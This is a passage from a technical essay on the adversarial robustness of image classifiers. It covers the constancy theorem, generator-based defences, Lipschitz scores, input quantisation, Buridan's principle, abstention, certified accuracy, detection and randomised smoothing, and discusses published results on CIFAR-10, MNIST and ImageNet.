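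Even without noise, ordinary photography connects the classes. Someone can photograph a frog in ever dimmer light until the picture is black, and do the same with a truck. Both sequences consist of real photographs and end at the same image. Film editors also blend images on purpose. A two-second dissolve from a frog to a truck at 25 frames per second takes 50 steps, and no step has to change a colour value by more than six levels. The frames form an ε-chain for ε = 8/255, so a classifier that is robust at that ε on every frame must give them all the same label.

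In these examples, the images in the middle show nothing recognisable or show both objects. Requiring robustness only on clear images of each class, which may still be well separated, avoids the problem. Objects that are themselves intermediate are harder to exclude. A clear photo of a pickup truck shows something between a car and a lorry, and a handwritten digit can be halfway between a 1 and a 7. CIFAR-10 has separate classes for automobiles and trucks, but its makers left pickup trucks out of both. Some of the gap between classes in a benchmark therefore comes from what its compilers chose to leave out.

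Strict disconnectedness also matters less than it seems. Two classes with disjoint supports are always a positive distance apart, because both supports are closed subsets of the bounded cube, but that distance may be far smaller than 2ε. Conversely, the supports may touch only at images that almost never occur. If leaving out images with total probability p makes the remaining classes 2r apart, the distance classifier for the remaining images is correct and has a radius of at least r on all but a share p of inputs. In practice, the important quantity is the p needed when r equals the attacker's perturbation size ε, and measurements on finite datasets do not determine it.

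### Generators that cannot leave a gap

Separated classes are a problem for image generators that turn a latent vector into an image by a continuous map G. If the latent vector consists of k normally distributed numbers, its possible values fill a k-dimensional space, which is connected. If the generator's range, the set of all its outputs, were exactly the union of two separated classes A and B, each latent vector could be labeled with the class of its output. This label map is continuous, because G is continuous and the classes are separated, so by the constancy theorem it uses only one label, and one of the classes must be missing from the range.

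A continuous generator that produces both frogs and trucks must therefore also produce images that belong to neither class. It can do so rarely if it is steep enough. Suppose that it produces A and B equally often, that they are 2r apart in ℓ2, and that G has Lipschitz constant L. The latent vectors for A are then at least 2r/L from those for B. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal variables, the share of outputs in neither class is at least

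1 − 2Φ(−r/L),

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This share is about 8% for r/L = 0.1 and 0.8% for r/L = 0.01.

In *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, Jang, Jha and Jha (2019) studied what this means for defences that use a generator to clean up inputs. To allow for noise in the data, they compare regions where the probability density exceeds a threshold instead of the supports. In their theorem, the latent vectors come from a mixture of normal distributions. They claim that if this mixture has fewer components than the data have separate pieces, the high-density region of the generator's output has a different number of pieces from that of the data.

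As stated, the theorem is too strong. Suppose each data point is 0 or 10, with equal probability, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A continuous generator can map each quantile of a single normal variable to the same quantile of the data, which reproduces the data distribution exactly, including both high-density regions. Its slope in the middle is about 270,000. The argument about the range still holds, since this generator can output 5, although only about 3 in 100,000 of its outputs lie between 4 and 6.

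Even such rare outputs matter to "invert and classify", the defence that Jang and colleagues examined. It searches for the latent vector whose output is closest to the incoming image, then passes that output to an ordinary classifier in place of the image. The search minimises distance regardless of how probable the output is, so it can select a rare one.

If the range were exactly the union of A and B, and the classifier were right on both, a perfect search would make this defence equivalent to the distance classifier. An attacker who moved an image of A by less than r could not change its label. But when the range also crosses the gap between A and B, the output closest to the attacked image may lie in that gap. If the attacker moved the image by t, this output can be up to 2t from the original image. The classifier must then be correct on images that belong to neither class, which is the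 difficulty the defence was meant to remove.

Jang and colleagues tested the defence on three artificial datasets in the plane: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and two concentric circles. They used two versions of the generator for each dataset, one with one fewer latent component than there were classes, and one that learned each class from its own component. They moved points 0.2 away from their class, perpendicular to it, and measured how far the cleaned-up points were from the originals.

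| Dataset | Average error, too few components | Average error, one component per class |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

By this measure, leaving the moved points alone would give an error of 0.2, so with too few components the defence made the average error larger than the attack alone did. With one component per class, the defence was slightly better than doing nothing for the half-moons and circles, but still worse for the spirals.

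The comparison does not isolate the effect of topology, because the second version also started a separate search in each class, and some of the first version's failures came from searches that began in the wrong class and got stuck there. A mixture of normal distributions also does not disconnect the latent space, because its density is positive everywhere. The mixture makes outputs between the classes less likely, but the generator's range still crosses the gap. A generator that takes the class label as a separate, discrete input has a disconnected latent space and can leave the gap empty.

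## Discontinuous decisions and where the discontinuity goes

Unlike a continuous generator, which has to pass through the gap between two classes, a classifier can jump across it, because a label map need not be continuous. One reply to the constancy theorem is therefore to give up continuity. Every useful classifier on the cube already does this when it picks the largest score. A computer can do this easily, since comparing two stored numbers takes a fixed number of steps.

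The reply is correct, but it implies the theorem's conclusion, because the label map jumps exactly at the inputs with robustness radius zero. Designers can influence only where the jumps lie, and therefore how close those jumps are to inputs that matter.

### Continuous scores for discontinuous labels

Whether a claim about continuity is true can depend on whether it refers to a classifier's scores or its labels. For example, the claim that a robust classifier should be smooth makes sense only for the score function, and the claim that no useful classifier is continuous is true only of the label map.

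Requiring a continuous score does not restrict the choice of boundary. For any two-label classifier on the cube, let the score at x be the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label, taken as positive for one label and negative for the other. This signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1. If x has the positive label and x′ the negative one, the straight segment between them crosses the boundary at some point z. The score at x is at most the distance from x to z, and the score at x′ is below zero by at most the distance from z to x′. These two distances add up to the distance from x to x′, so the scores differ by no more than that.

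von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, claim the same constant for every space in which a path joins any two points. That is too general, because the proof needs the straight segment. In a horseshoe-shaped space whose tips are 0.1 apart and have different labels, the scores at the tips can be 0.1 and −0.1, which requires a constant of 2.

*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) has a related theorem. If both label regions of a two-label classifier are closed sets, some score with Lipschitz constant 1 has the right sign at every input. Two such regions cannot fill a connected space, because each would also be open. The theorem therefore concerns inputs that fall into separate pieces, although the score is also defined in the gap between them. The paper emphasises that limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts the slope of the score, not the shape of the boundary, and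 its networks with constant 1 could fit an almost fractal boundary.

### How steep the score must be

Suppose that a score must equal −1 on class A and +1 on class B, and that the closest points a and b of the two classes are a distance w apart. Then

2 = |g(b) − g(a)| ≤ L · w, so L ≥ 2/w.

In the earlier example with data in [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], w is 0.2, so the constant must be at least 10. A score that is −1 up to 0.4, rises linearly to +1 at 0.6, and stays there has a constant of exactly 10. Its guaranteed radius at 0.4 is 1/10, which equals the actual distance to the cut at 0.5.

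The classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so a Lipschitz constant of about 9.4 is enough. Any constant up to 255/8, or about 32, is small enough to guarantee robustness at radius 8/255. As the gap between classes shrinks to zero, the required constant grows without limit. If the classes touch, no continuous score can be −1 on all of one and +1 on all of the other.

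These constants depend on the choice of −1 and +1 as the scores. Von Berg and colleagues point out that multiplying a score by any positive number doesn't change any labels. Dividing the score in the example by 10 reduces its Lipschitz constant to 1, but the scores at 0.4 and 0.6 become −0.1 and +0.1, so the guaranteed radius is still 0.1. A network with constant 1 can therefore be less robust than one with constant 10.

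To avoid this problem, they use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which depends only on the label map. They prove an upper limit on it for classifiers that fit noisy training labels better than any classifier of the same family could predict new ones. With n training points in d dimensions and p parameters, where p is at least n, the average distance is, with high probability, at most of the order of

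√(p/(nd)).

With about as many parameters as training points, this distance is of the order of 1/√d. To keep it from shrinking as the dimension grows, the network needs about n · d parameters. The theorem also covers networks with discontinuous internal steps, whereas an earlier one by Bubeck and Sellke required functions with a Lipschitz constant, so making a network discontinuous inside does not remove the need for many parameters. But the theorem assumes that the inputs concentrate as strongly as points on a sphere of radius 1, which is doubtful for photographs.

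### The claim that continuity conflicts with robustness

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, argue that a continuous function cannot effectively learn the best robust classifier. Their "hypothesis" is a real-valued score h whose sign gives the label. This makes their claim much stronger than the same claim about the label map, which would follow directly from the constancy theorem.

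Their main theorem turns the question into one about holomorphic functions, which are functions of complex variables that have a complex derivative throughout their domain. Let M be the decision boundary of the best classifier, and suppose that each small piece of M is the zero set of some holomorphic function. The proof connects the existence of a continuous score for the whole boundary with the existence of a single holomorphic function f that is zero exactly on M. Given such an f, they define

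h(x) = |f(x)| · t(x),

where t(x) is +1 or −1 according to the best label. The score h is continuous, although t is not, because |f| falls to zero where t jumps.

The same construction works without holomorphic functions if we replace |f(x)| with the distance from x to M. Then h is continuous for any boundary and has the right sign everywhere except on the boundary. The theorem therefore cannot show that some classification tasks are impossible for continuous scores.

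A continuous score cannot stay close to +1 on one side of the boundary and close to −1 on the other. Arbitrarily close to any boundary point, the score must be off by almost 1 or more on at least one side. This error affects a training loss that depends on the size of the score, but it does not change the label. If there is a gap between the classes, the score can change from +1 to −1 entirely within the gap and be exactly right on the data.

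Barati and colleagues criticize Yang and colleagues for assuming that locally good continuous classifiers can always be merged into a globally good one. But the distance classifier in the previous section needs no merging, because its score comes directly from the distances to the two classes.

Their experimental evidence comes from MNIST and three similar collections of small greyscale images. They trained one classifier on ordinary images and collected adversarial examples against it, keeping those to which it gave only small scores. They then trained a second classifier on these examples with the correct labels, and a third on both the ordinary images and the adversarial examples. The table gives the accuracy on unseen images of each kind for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing.

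| Trained on | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 89.0% | 0% | 75.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial examples | 30.2% | 90.0% | 36.1% | 75.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 74.1% |

The third classifier is within three percentage points of the better specialist in every column. In another test, with ordinary neural networks, a single network had a significantly higher loss on all four collections than a pair of specialists with a switch between them. When the task was to imitate a continuous function, the difference was not significant.

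This could be an effect of discontinuity, but it could equally come from training one network of limited size on two tasks in a short run. Combining the specialists does not require a jump in the score either. If the two sets of images are separated by any positive distance, the specialists' scores can be blended using a weight that changes continuously from 0 on one set to 1 on the other. The blended score is continuous and equals the right specialist's score on each set.

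Barati and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effects of their design choices and that, without a proof, the question remains open. On CIFAR-10 their method failed at the first step, with a classifier that was only 25% accurate. They also note that an attacker who knew both specialists and the switch could evade both, so the experiments do not show that a discontinuous score is robust.

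### Rounding the input

Another proposal introduces the jumps before the network does anything. Quantisation rounds each colour value to one of k evenly spaced levels:

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 1/2⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. All images that round to the same values form a cell, and the classifier gives the whole cell one label. Small changes inside a cell then have no effect at all. The decision boundary can lie only along the edges of cells, where an arbitrarily small change moves the image into the next one. With two levels, a value of 0.3 stays "black" under any change of less than 0.2, but a value of 0.49 turns "white" after a change of 0.01.

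Coarser rounding produces fewer edges and larger jumps. With eight levels there are seven edges, and 44% of the range lies within 8/255 of one. If the values in a CIFAR-10 image are evenly spread, an attacker can push about 1,350 of its 3,072 values across an edge. The rounded value of each then changes by 1/7 of the range, or about 36 intensity levels, although the attacker changed the original by at most eight. With two levels, the attacker can push only about 190 values across the single edge, but each rounded value changes by the full range.

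*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) found that rounding pixel values is a good defense against adversarial attacks on MNIST. Nearly all pixels in those images are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves a pixel across the rounding threshold at 0.5. Under attacks of this size, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 75.39% and an adversarially trained network's from 92.72% to 97.32%.

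The CIFAR-10 results were much weaker. In the table, the attacker can change each value by two intensity levels for the ordinary network and by eight for the adversarially trained one.

| Levels per colour value | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Ordinary network, under attack | Adversarially trained, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |
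| 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% | 87.09% | 47.11% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% | 74.59% | 34.30% |

Retraining the ordinary network on images with two levels improved its figures to 80.38% and 46.44%, but this robustness covers changes of only two intensity levels and comes with a loss of nearly 15 points of accuracy.

Quantisation might put the edges between cells in the wrong places. Chen and colleagues give the example of one-pixel images in which one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 or 1 merges the classes, whereas rounding to 0.6 or 1 keeps them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the permitted colours from the dataset. With 300 colours, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 91.3% accurate on unaltered images but 7.6% accurate under attack. The colours in photographs do not form well-separated clusters, so preserving accuracy requires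 many small cells, which leaves many pixels close to an edge. Quantisation thus needs much the same separation between pixel values that a robust classifier needs between classes.

Rounding also makes attacks look harder than they are. Attackers usually follow the gradient of the score, and rounding the input makes this gradient zero almost everywhere. Chen and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by computing the scores with the real rounding and the gradient with a smooth approximation.

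Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed putting jumps inside the network for this purpose. Their layers keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, so the output jumps when a slight change to the image alters which values are largest. They reported that their networks withstood attacks better than ordinary ones, even when the attacker knew the network's internals. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that this design makes the predictions jump and destroys the useful gradient information. Hiding the gradient makes the nearest boundary point harder to find but does not move it farther away. A score that jumps also has no Lipschitz constant, so a large score gap no longer guarantees a radius within which the prediction stays the same.

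### Buridan's principle

A label map can jump from one label to another because it is a mathematical function, and nothing has to move between the labels. A physical device that makes a decision needs time to settle into one of its final states. In *Buridan's Principle*, first written in 1984, Leslie Lamport (2012) applies the connectedness argument to such devices. Under this principle, no device can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input has a continuous range of values.

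The name comes from the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan and a donkey that starves between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Put the bales at 0 and 1, and let the donkey start at x. Let A_t(x) be its position at time t, and suppose it stays at a bale once it gets there. A donkey that starts at a bale does not move, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the position at time t is a continuous function of the starting point, as physical laws generally imply. By the intermediate value theorem, some starting point x then gives A_t(x) = 1/2. Starting points close enough to x also leave the donkey strictly between the bales, so an interval of them leads to no decision by time t. This holds for every t, however large.

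This is a physical instance of the constancy theorem. If every starting point led to a bale by time t, A_t would be a continuous map from the connected interval [0,1] to the discrete set {0, 1}, and the donkey would reach the same bale from every starting point.

A simple model shows how a continuous process can look like a jump. Suppose the donkey's distance from the midpoint doubles every second until it reaches a bale. After t seconds, the undecided starting points form an interval of width 2^(−t), across which A_t rises from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant of A_t is therefore 2^t, or about a billion after 30 seconds. The position at any finite time is a continuous function of the starting point, but its limit as t goes to infinity is discontinuous.

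Removing the time limit on a decision avoids the problem in some cases. Lamport describes a driver who must pass to the left or right of a tree in the middle of the road. If the driver keeps a constant speed, the car will hit the tree on some approaches. A driver who can slow down and stop never hits it, but could in principle remain stopped in front of it indefinitely. At a railway crossing, the approaching train imposes a time limit, so for some range of arrival times the car is still on the track when the train comes.

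### Continuity for devices

An obvious objection is that the final state of many devices is a discontinuous function of the input. For example, a flip-flop, the circuit that stores one bit, can start at any voltage in a continuous range but ends at one of two. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, answer this objection by treating the output as the full history of the voltage over time. Two histories count as close if their voltages stay close throughout a long but finite period, even if they diverge afterwards.

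Their example is a device that receives one pulse on each of two wires and must report which came first by emitting a positive or negative pulse. If the two arrive almost together, either answer is acceptable, but the device must give one. Under this notion of closeness, a pulse that comes later and later approaches the history in which no pulse ever comes. A positive answer can therefore be changed continuously into a negative one by delaying the positive pulse without limit until there is no pulse, then introducing a negative pulse arbitrarily late and moving it earlier. No such path exists if every answer must come before a fixed time r.

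The proof then needs three facts:

- the output history depends continuously on the input history;
- a continuous path joins any two possible inputs;
- no continuous path within the histories that contain an answer by time r joins a positive answer to a negative one.

If one input produces a positive answer and another produces a negative answer, the path between them maps to a continuous path of output histories. That path must include a history with no answer by time r. The flip-flop's final states are not a counterexample, because they describe the limit of the history rather than the part before time r.

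The first fact is the physical claim. Lamport and Palais state that it follows from fairly natural assumptions for devices that obey ordinary differential equations, including those with time delays. They knew of no general result for partial differential equations. They also note that no approximate theory can show that a real device would take literally forever to decide, so the safe conclusion is that it must occasionally take much longer than usual.

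### Undecided circuits

In computing, an arbiter is a device that makes a discrete decision from a continuous input. In the classic case, the interrupt, a keyboard or disk sets a flag when it needs attention, and the processor checks the flag on every instruction. If the device and processor do not share a clock, the processor may check while the flag's voltage is still changing. If 0 volts represents 0 and 5 volts represents 1, an undecided circuit may then output 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer read as 0 and others as 1. Handling the interrupt now or one instruction later would make little difference, but failing to decide between them causes errors.

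Lamport writes that engineers overlooked the problem for years because they did not believe their circuits could produce values halfway between 0 and 1, and that some computers probably failed once or twice a week as a result. A circuit built to find the critical inputs can cause an arbiter to hang for milliseconds when it would normally decide within a microsecond.

Most of a computer's decisions do not have this problem, because their inputs are not continuous. A stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the processor does not read the bit while the voltage is changing. A classifier can avoid the problem in the same way if its inputs are confined to separated sets.

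Adding a default action for hard cases, such as stopping at the crossing when in doubt, does not get around the principle. The driver must then decide whether the case is hard, which is another discrete decision on the same continuous input. A classifier that can decline to answer has the same problem.

Another suggestion is that noise prevents the delay, since random vibrations soon knock a ball off a knife edge. Lamport replies that noise prevents anyone from balancing the ball on purpose, but is as likely to keep a randomly placed ball up as to knock it down. In Lamport and Palais's framework, noise is another unpredictable input, which changes which inputs cause a delay but does not eliminate them.

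Lamport argues that a quantum device can fail to decide by a deadline, even though measuring an electron's spin gives only "up" or "down". He imagines a device in which the flag sets an electron's spin and a magnet then deflects the electron into one of two detectors. Getting the answer by a deadline requires confining the electron's starting position. By the uncertainty principle, its speed then has no upper limit, so it has some probability of passing too fast for the magnet to deflect it and flying between the detectors. Lamport had no general proof that quantum devices obey Buridan's principle, but he cites a later analysis that supports his conclusion about this device.

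Engineers accept that the delay is possible and make it rare. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, as in the donkey model. Suppose that it halves every nanosecond and that the circuit makes a million decisions a second. If the computer allows 30 nanoseconds for each decision, it fails on average once every 18 minutes. If it allows 60, it fails about once in 36,000 years. The processor can gain time by deciding whether to interrupt its work after the third instruction from now instead of after the current one. A computer could also wait until each decision is made, but most designs start every instruction on a clock tick.

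The principle also applies to converting light into an image file, since Lamport lists video input among the places where a computer faces a similar problem. For example, the converter must choose between intensity levels 100 and 101 for a voltage that can lie anywhere between them. Lamport does not say how often such converters fail. Once the file exists, its values are discrete, so the classifier no longer has a continuous input. It can label two neighbouring files on opposite sides of the decision boundary as quickly as any others, and an attacker who alters files gains nothing from the converter's delay.

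## Outputs other than a single label

The constancy theorem concerns maps into a discrete set, so another way to avoid its conclusion is to change what the classifier returns. It could return several labels, decline to answer, or give a probability for each label. Each option lets the classifier avoid switching directly from one label to another near the decision boundary, but makes its output harder to act on.

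### Sets of labels

Zhou and colleagues construct a set-valued replacement for any classifier on a cube. At each input x, it returns every label that occurs arbitrarily close to x, including the label of x itself. It returns a single label away from the decision boundary and at least two on the boundary.

Take the grey pixel that a classifier labels "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" from 0.5 upwards. At 0.48, the interval from 0.47 to 0.49 contains only dark inputs, so the answer is {dark}. Every interval around 0.5 contains inputs of both labels, so the answer there is {dark, bright}. The replacement F is therefore

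F(x) = {dark} for x < 0.5, {dark, bright} for x = 0.5, and {bright} for x > 0.5.

Whether F is continuous depends on which families of answers count as open. If each of the three answers formed an open set by itself, the constancy theorem would apply to sets of labels just as it does to labels. F would then be discontinuous, because it gives {dark, bright} only at the input 0.5, and the set containing only that input is not open.

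Zhou and colleagues instead use the Scott topology, which treats a smaller set of labels as a more informative answer. For a finite list of labels, a family of answers is open if it contains every non-empty subset of each of its members. If the labels are dark and bright, the possible answers are {dark}, {bright} and {dark, bright}. The family containing only {dark} is open, but the only open family that contains {dark, bright} is the family of all three answers. The space of answers is therefore connected, because if it were split into two disjoint open families, the one containing {dark, bright} would contain every answer and the other would be empty.

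Under this topology, F is continuous at x if a small enough change in x adds no labels to the answer, though it may remove some. Moving from 0.5 to 0.51 shrinks {dark, bright} to {bright}, which is allowed. At 0.49, no change smaller than 0.01 affects the answer. So F is continuous but not constant.

Any more precise continuous alternative sometimes omits the classifier's own label. Suppose that G is continuous and that G(x) always includes the label f(x). Near x, G returns only labels in G(x), so G(x) must include every label that f uses arbitrarily close to x. Zhou and colleagues also prove that any such G returns more than one label somewhere, unless f is constant. If G always returned one label, it would be a continuous map from the cube to single labels.

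The boundary usually has no volume, so F gives a single label almost everywhere. But F returns both labels at every input if the classifier's label depends on whether the first pixel value is rational. Zhou and colleagues add that it is an open problem whether F can be computed in general. In practice, one has to use a looser approximation, which may return several labels over a region with positive volume.

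F also gives little protection against an attacker, who can still replace {dark} with {bright} by moving the pixel from 0.499 to 0.501. To protect against changes of up to ε, the classifier can return every label that occurs within ε of the input. The answer for an altered image then always includes the label of the original. With ε = 0.1, the pixel classifier returns both labels for pixel values between 0.4 and 0.6.

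When there are many labels, label sets can grow too large to be informative. Robust conformal prediction produces sets that contain the correct label with a chosen probability, even under attack. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network that averaged its answers over only 64 noisy copies of each image returned all ten labels for every test image.

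### A band of abstentions

A classifier can also abstain when its top labels have similar scores. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier globally robust at size ε if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it either gives both the same label or abstains on at least one.

The chain version of the constancy theorem does not apply to this condition. The theorem relies on each input in a chain having the same label as the next, but this condition allows an ε-chain to go from "cat" to "dog" if it passes through at least one abstention. For ε = 8/255, the 32-step chain from the frog photograph to the truck photograph must likewise contain an abstention.

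For example, suppose the score on [0,1] is g(x) = x − 0.5, with a cut at x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. If the classifier abstains on [0.45, 0.55], its "dark" inputs lie below 0.45 and its "bright" inputs above 0.55. Every dark input is then more than 0.1 from every bright one, so no permitted change turns one label into the other.

But an attacker can still move an input from 0.44, where the classifier answers "dark", to 0.54, on the bright side of the cut. The classifier abstains there, so the label changes to "bright" only if someone resolves abstentions by the sign of g. Widening the abstention band to |g| ≤ 0.1, that is to [0.4, 0.6], prevents this too, because no permitted change can then move a labelled input across the cut.

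The table compares the two bands with a classifier that always answers, for inputs spread evenly over [0,1].

| Share of inputs | No abstention | Abstaining on [0.45, 0.55] | Abstaining on [0.4, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer even without an attack | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Attacker can switch the label | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker can force an abstention | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Label survives every permitted change | 80% | 70% | 60% |

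Abstention stops the attacker from switching labels but lowers the share of inputs that keep an answer under attack. No choice of band removes forced abstentions, because abstention adds one more output to a discrete list and the constancy theorem applies to the longer list too. With the narrower band, for example, the classifier answers "dark" just below 0.45 and abstains at 0.45.

### Networks that check their own margin

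For a neural network, nobody can draw the band by hand. Leino and colleagues use Lipschitz constants instead. Let K_i be a Lipschitz constant for the score F_i, and let j be the label with the highest score at x. A change of size ε can lower F_j by at most K_j · ε and raise F_i by at most K_i · ε. The network therefore answers j only if

F_j(x) − F_i(x) > (K_i + K_j) · ε for every other label i,

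and otherwise abstains. If "cat" scores 0.7, "dog" scores 0.4 and both constants are 1, the network answers "cat" for ε = 0.1, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. For ε = 0.2 it abstains, because 0.3 is less than 0.4.

Every answer that passes this test has a robustness radius of at least ε in the underlying classifier, as with the wider band in the example. Leino and colleagues prove that running the test with ε/2 is enough for global robustness at ε, as with the narrower band. During training, they treat abstention as an extra label that is never correct, so the network learns to keep its constants small and its score gaps wide.

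The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the bound guarantees a radius of at least ε. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 36/255 in ℓ2, Leino and colleagues reached 58.4%, compared with 77.0% accuracy when the network always answers. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by only about two thirds of an intensity level.

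Certified accuracy has risen considerably since then. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve ℓ2 lengths, and other steps that never increase distances, so the whole network has Lipschitz constant 1. Adding artificial images to the training data raised its best certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 73.2% to 81.7%.

ImageNet remains much harder. One of their networks has an accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. Another, which they trained for a radius of 1, has an accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind current language models, with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, because its output can change arbitrarily fast for large inputs.

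### Withheld answers and forced abstentions

These figures allow an estimate of how often a useful classifier would have to abstain. Suppose the best CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues answers only when its guaranteed radius exceeds 36/255. If it always answered, it would label 92.7% of the test images correctly. It labels only 81.7% correctly with a radius above 36/255, so it withholds correct answers for 11.0% of the images. It may also abstain on some or all of the 7.3% that it gets wrong, so its abstention rate on unaltered images is between 11.0% and 18.3%.

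An attacker can force further abstentions, but the same bound limits how many. Changing an image by some distance reduces its guaranteed radius by at most that distance. An image with a guaranteed radius above 72/255 therefore still passes the test after any change of up to 36/255. Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 68.6% at 72/255, so the network still classifies at least that share of the images correctly. The attacker can make it abstain on at most a further 13.1%.

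On ImageNet, the test would withhold a larger share of the correct answers, about 28% at radius 36/255 and, for the other network, about 45% at radius 1.

Geometry alone can require frequent abstention if the inputs are spread out. Suppose that inputs fill the cube evenly, that a classifier gives two labels to regions of equal volume, and that these regions are more than ε apart in ℓ2. By the cube inequality of Shafahi and colleagues, the classifier must abstain on at least

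1 − 2Φ(−√(2π) · ε/2)

of all inputs, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. For ε = 0.5 this is about 47%, whatever the dimension. Real photographs fill almost none of the cube, and if their classes are more than ε apart, a classifier could in principle abstain only on images that never occur.

How much a forced abstention matters depends on what happens to the input afterwards. If a machine that reads cheques passes doubtful ones to a clerk, making it abstain doesn't help an attacker who wants it to misread an amount, but it does help one who wants to overload the clerks.

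### Detecting an attack and classifying correctly

Many proposed defences try to detect altered images and reject them instead of labelling them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows that this at most doubles the size of the perturbations a defence can handle, if computation is unlimited.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that may also reject an input. A detector is robust at an image x, for alterations of size up to ε, if it labels the unaltered x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version. Rejecting the unaltered x counts as an error.

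In the earlier example, the classifier that abstains on [0.45, 0.55] is a robust detector for 90% of the inputs at ε = 0.1. The plain cut at 0.5, which never abstains, is also robust for 90% of the inputs, but only for changes of less than 0.05. Tramèr proved that such an exchange is always possible. Given a detector for size ε, one can build a classifier that handles an input x′ as follows:

- if the detector labels x′, give that label;
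- if it rejects x′, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that it does not reject, and give the label of that input;
- if there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust at x and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to x′. If the detector labels x′, the label is correct. If it rejects x′, the search will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector labels x. The search may find a different input z, but z is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Since the detector does not reject z, it must label z correctly. The new classifier is therefore robust at x for size ε/2.

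Conversely, a classifier robust to perturbations of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector for perturbations of size ε. The detector rejects an input x′ if the classifier gives a different label to any input within ε/2 of x′. Let x be an input at which the classifier is robust, and suppose that the detector accepts some x′ within ε of x. The midpoint between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is robust at x, and it gives x′ the same label because the detector accepted x′. So the label of x′ is correct.

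Tramèr states this second result for every distance metric, but the proof needs a midpoint between the two inputs. If the input space consists of just two points at distance ε, with different correct labels, a classifier can be robust at both points to perturbations of size ε/2, but no detector can be robust at both to perturbations of size ε. On the cube, midpoints exist under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The main limitation is that searching every input near x′ is intractable for a typical neural network, so the first construction shows that a classifier exists but doesn't provide a usable one. The second is easier to approximate, because a network with a guaranteed radius can reject any input it cannot certify, as the margin test does. The CIFAR-10 network from Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, so adding the test makes it a robust detector for at least 81.7%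 of images at 72/255.

Neither construction needs more training data. Tramèr therefore uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than any known in 2021. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have at least 75% robust accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy for changes of up to 1.45, where the best known figure was 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which did not take the detector into account.

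An implausible classifier is weaker evidence that a claim is false if extra computation at the moment of classification could make networks much more robust. Tramèr knew of no way to achieve this, and cited evidence that a lack of data was the limiting factor. The argument is weaker for certified defences, since unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby input. Even so, one certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, close to the 37% that an efficient certified detector reached at 8/255.

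The factor of two comes entirely from treating forced rejections as harmless. If they count as failures, the detector must label every altered image correctly, which is the original task at the full ε.

### Probabilities and randomised smoothing

A classifier that returns probabilities outputs k non-negative numbers, one for each label, that add up to 1. If p and q are two such lists, so is (1 − t)p + tq for every t from 0 to 1. A straight segment therefore joins any two possible outputs, so the output space is connected and the constancy theorem no longer applies. For the grey pixel, the map that gives "bright" probability x and "dark" probability 1 − x is continuous but not constant.

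Most neural networks already turn their scores into probabilities continuously, but those probabilities can still change sharply when the input changes slightly. Randomised smoothing limits how sharply they change by classifying many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and recording how often each label comes up.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f. They add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image x, and let the smoothed classifier choose the label that f most often gives to the noisy copies. If the top label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the choice stays the same under every ℓ2 change smaller than

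R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

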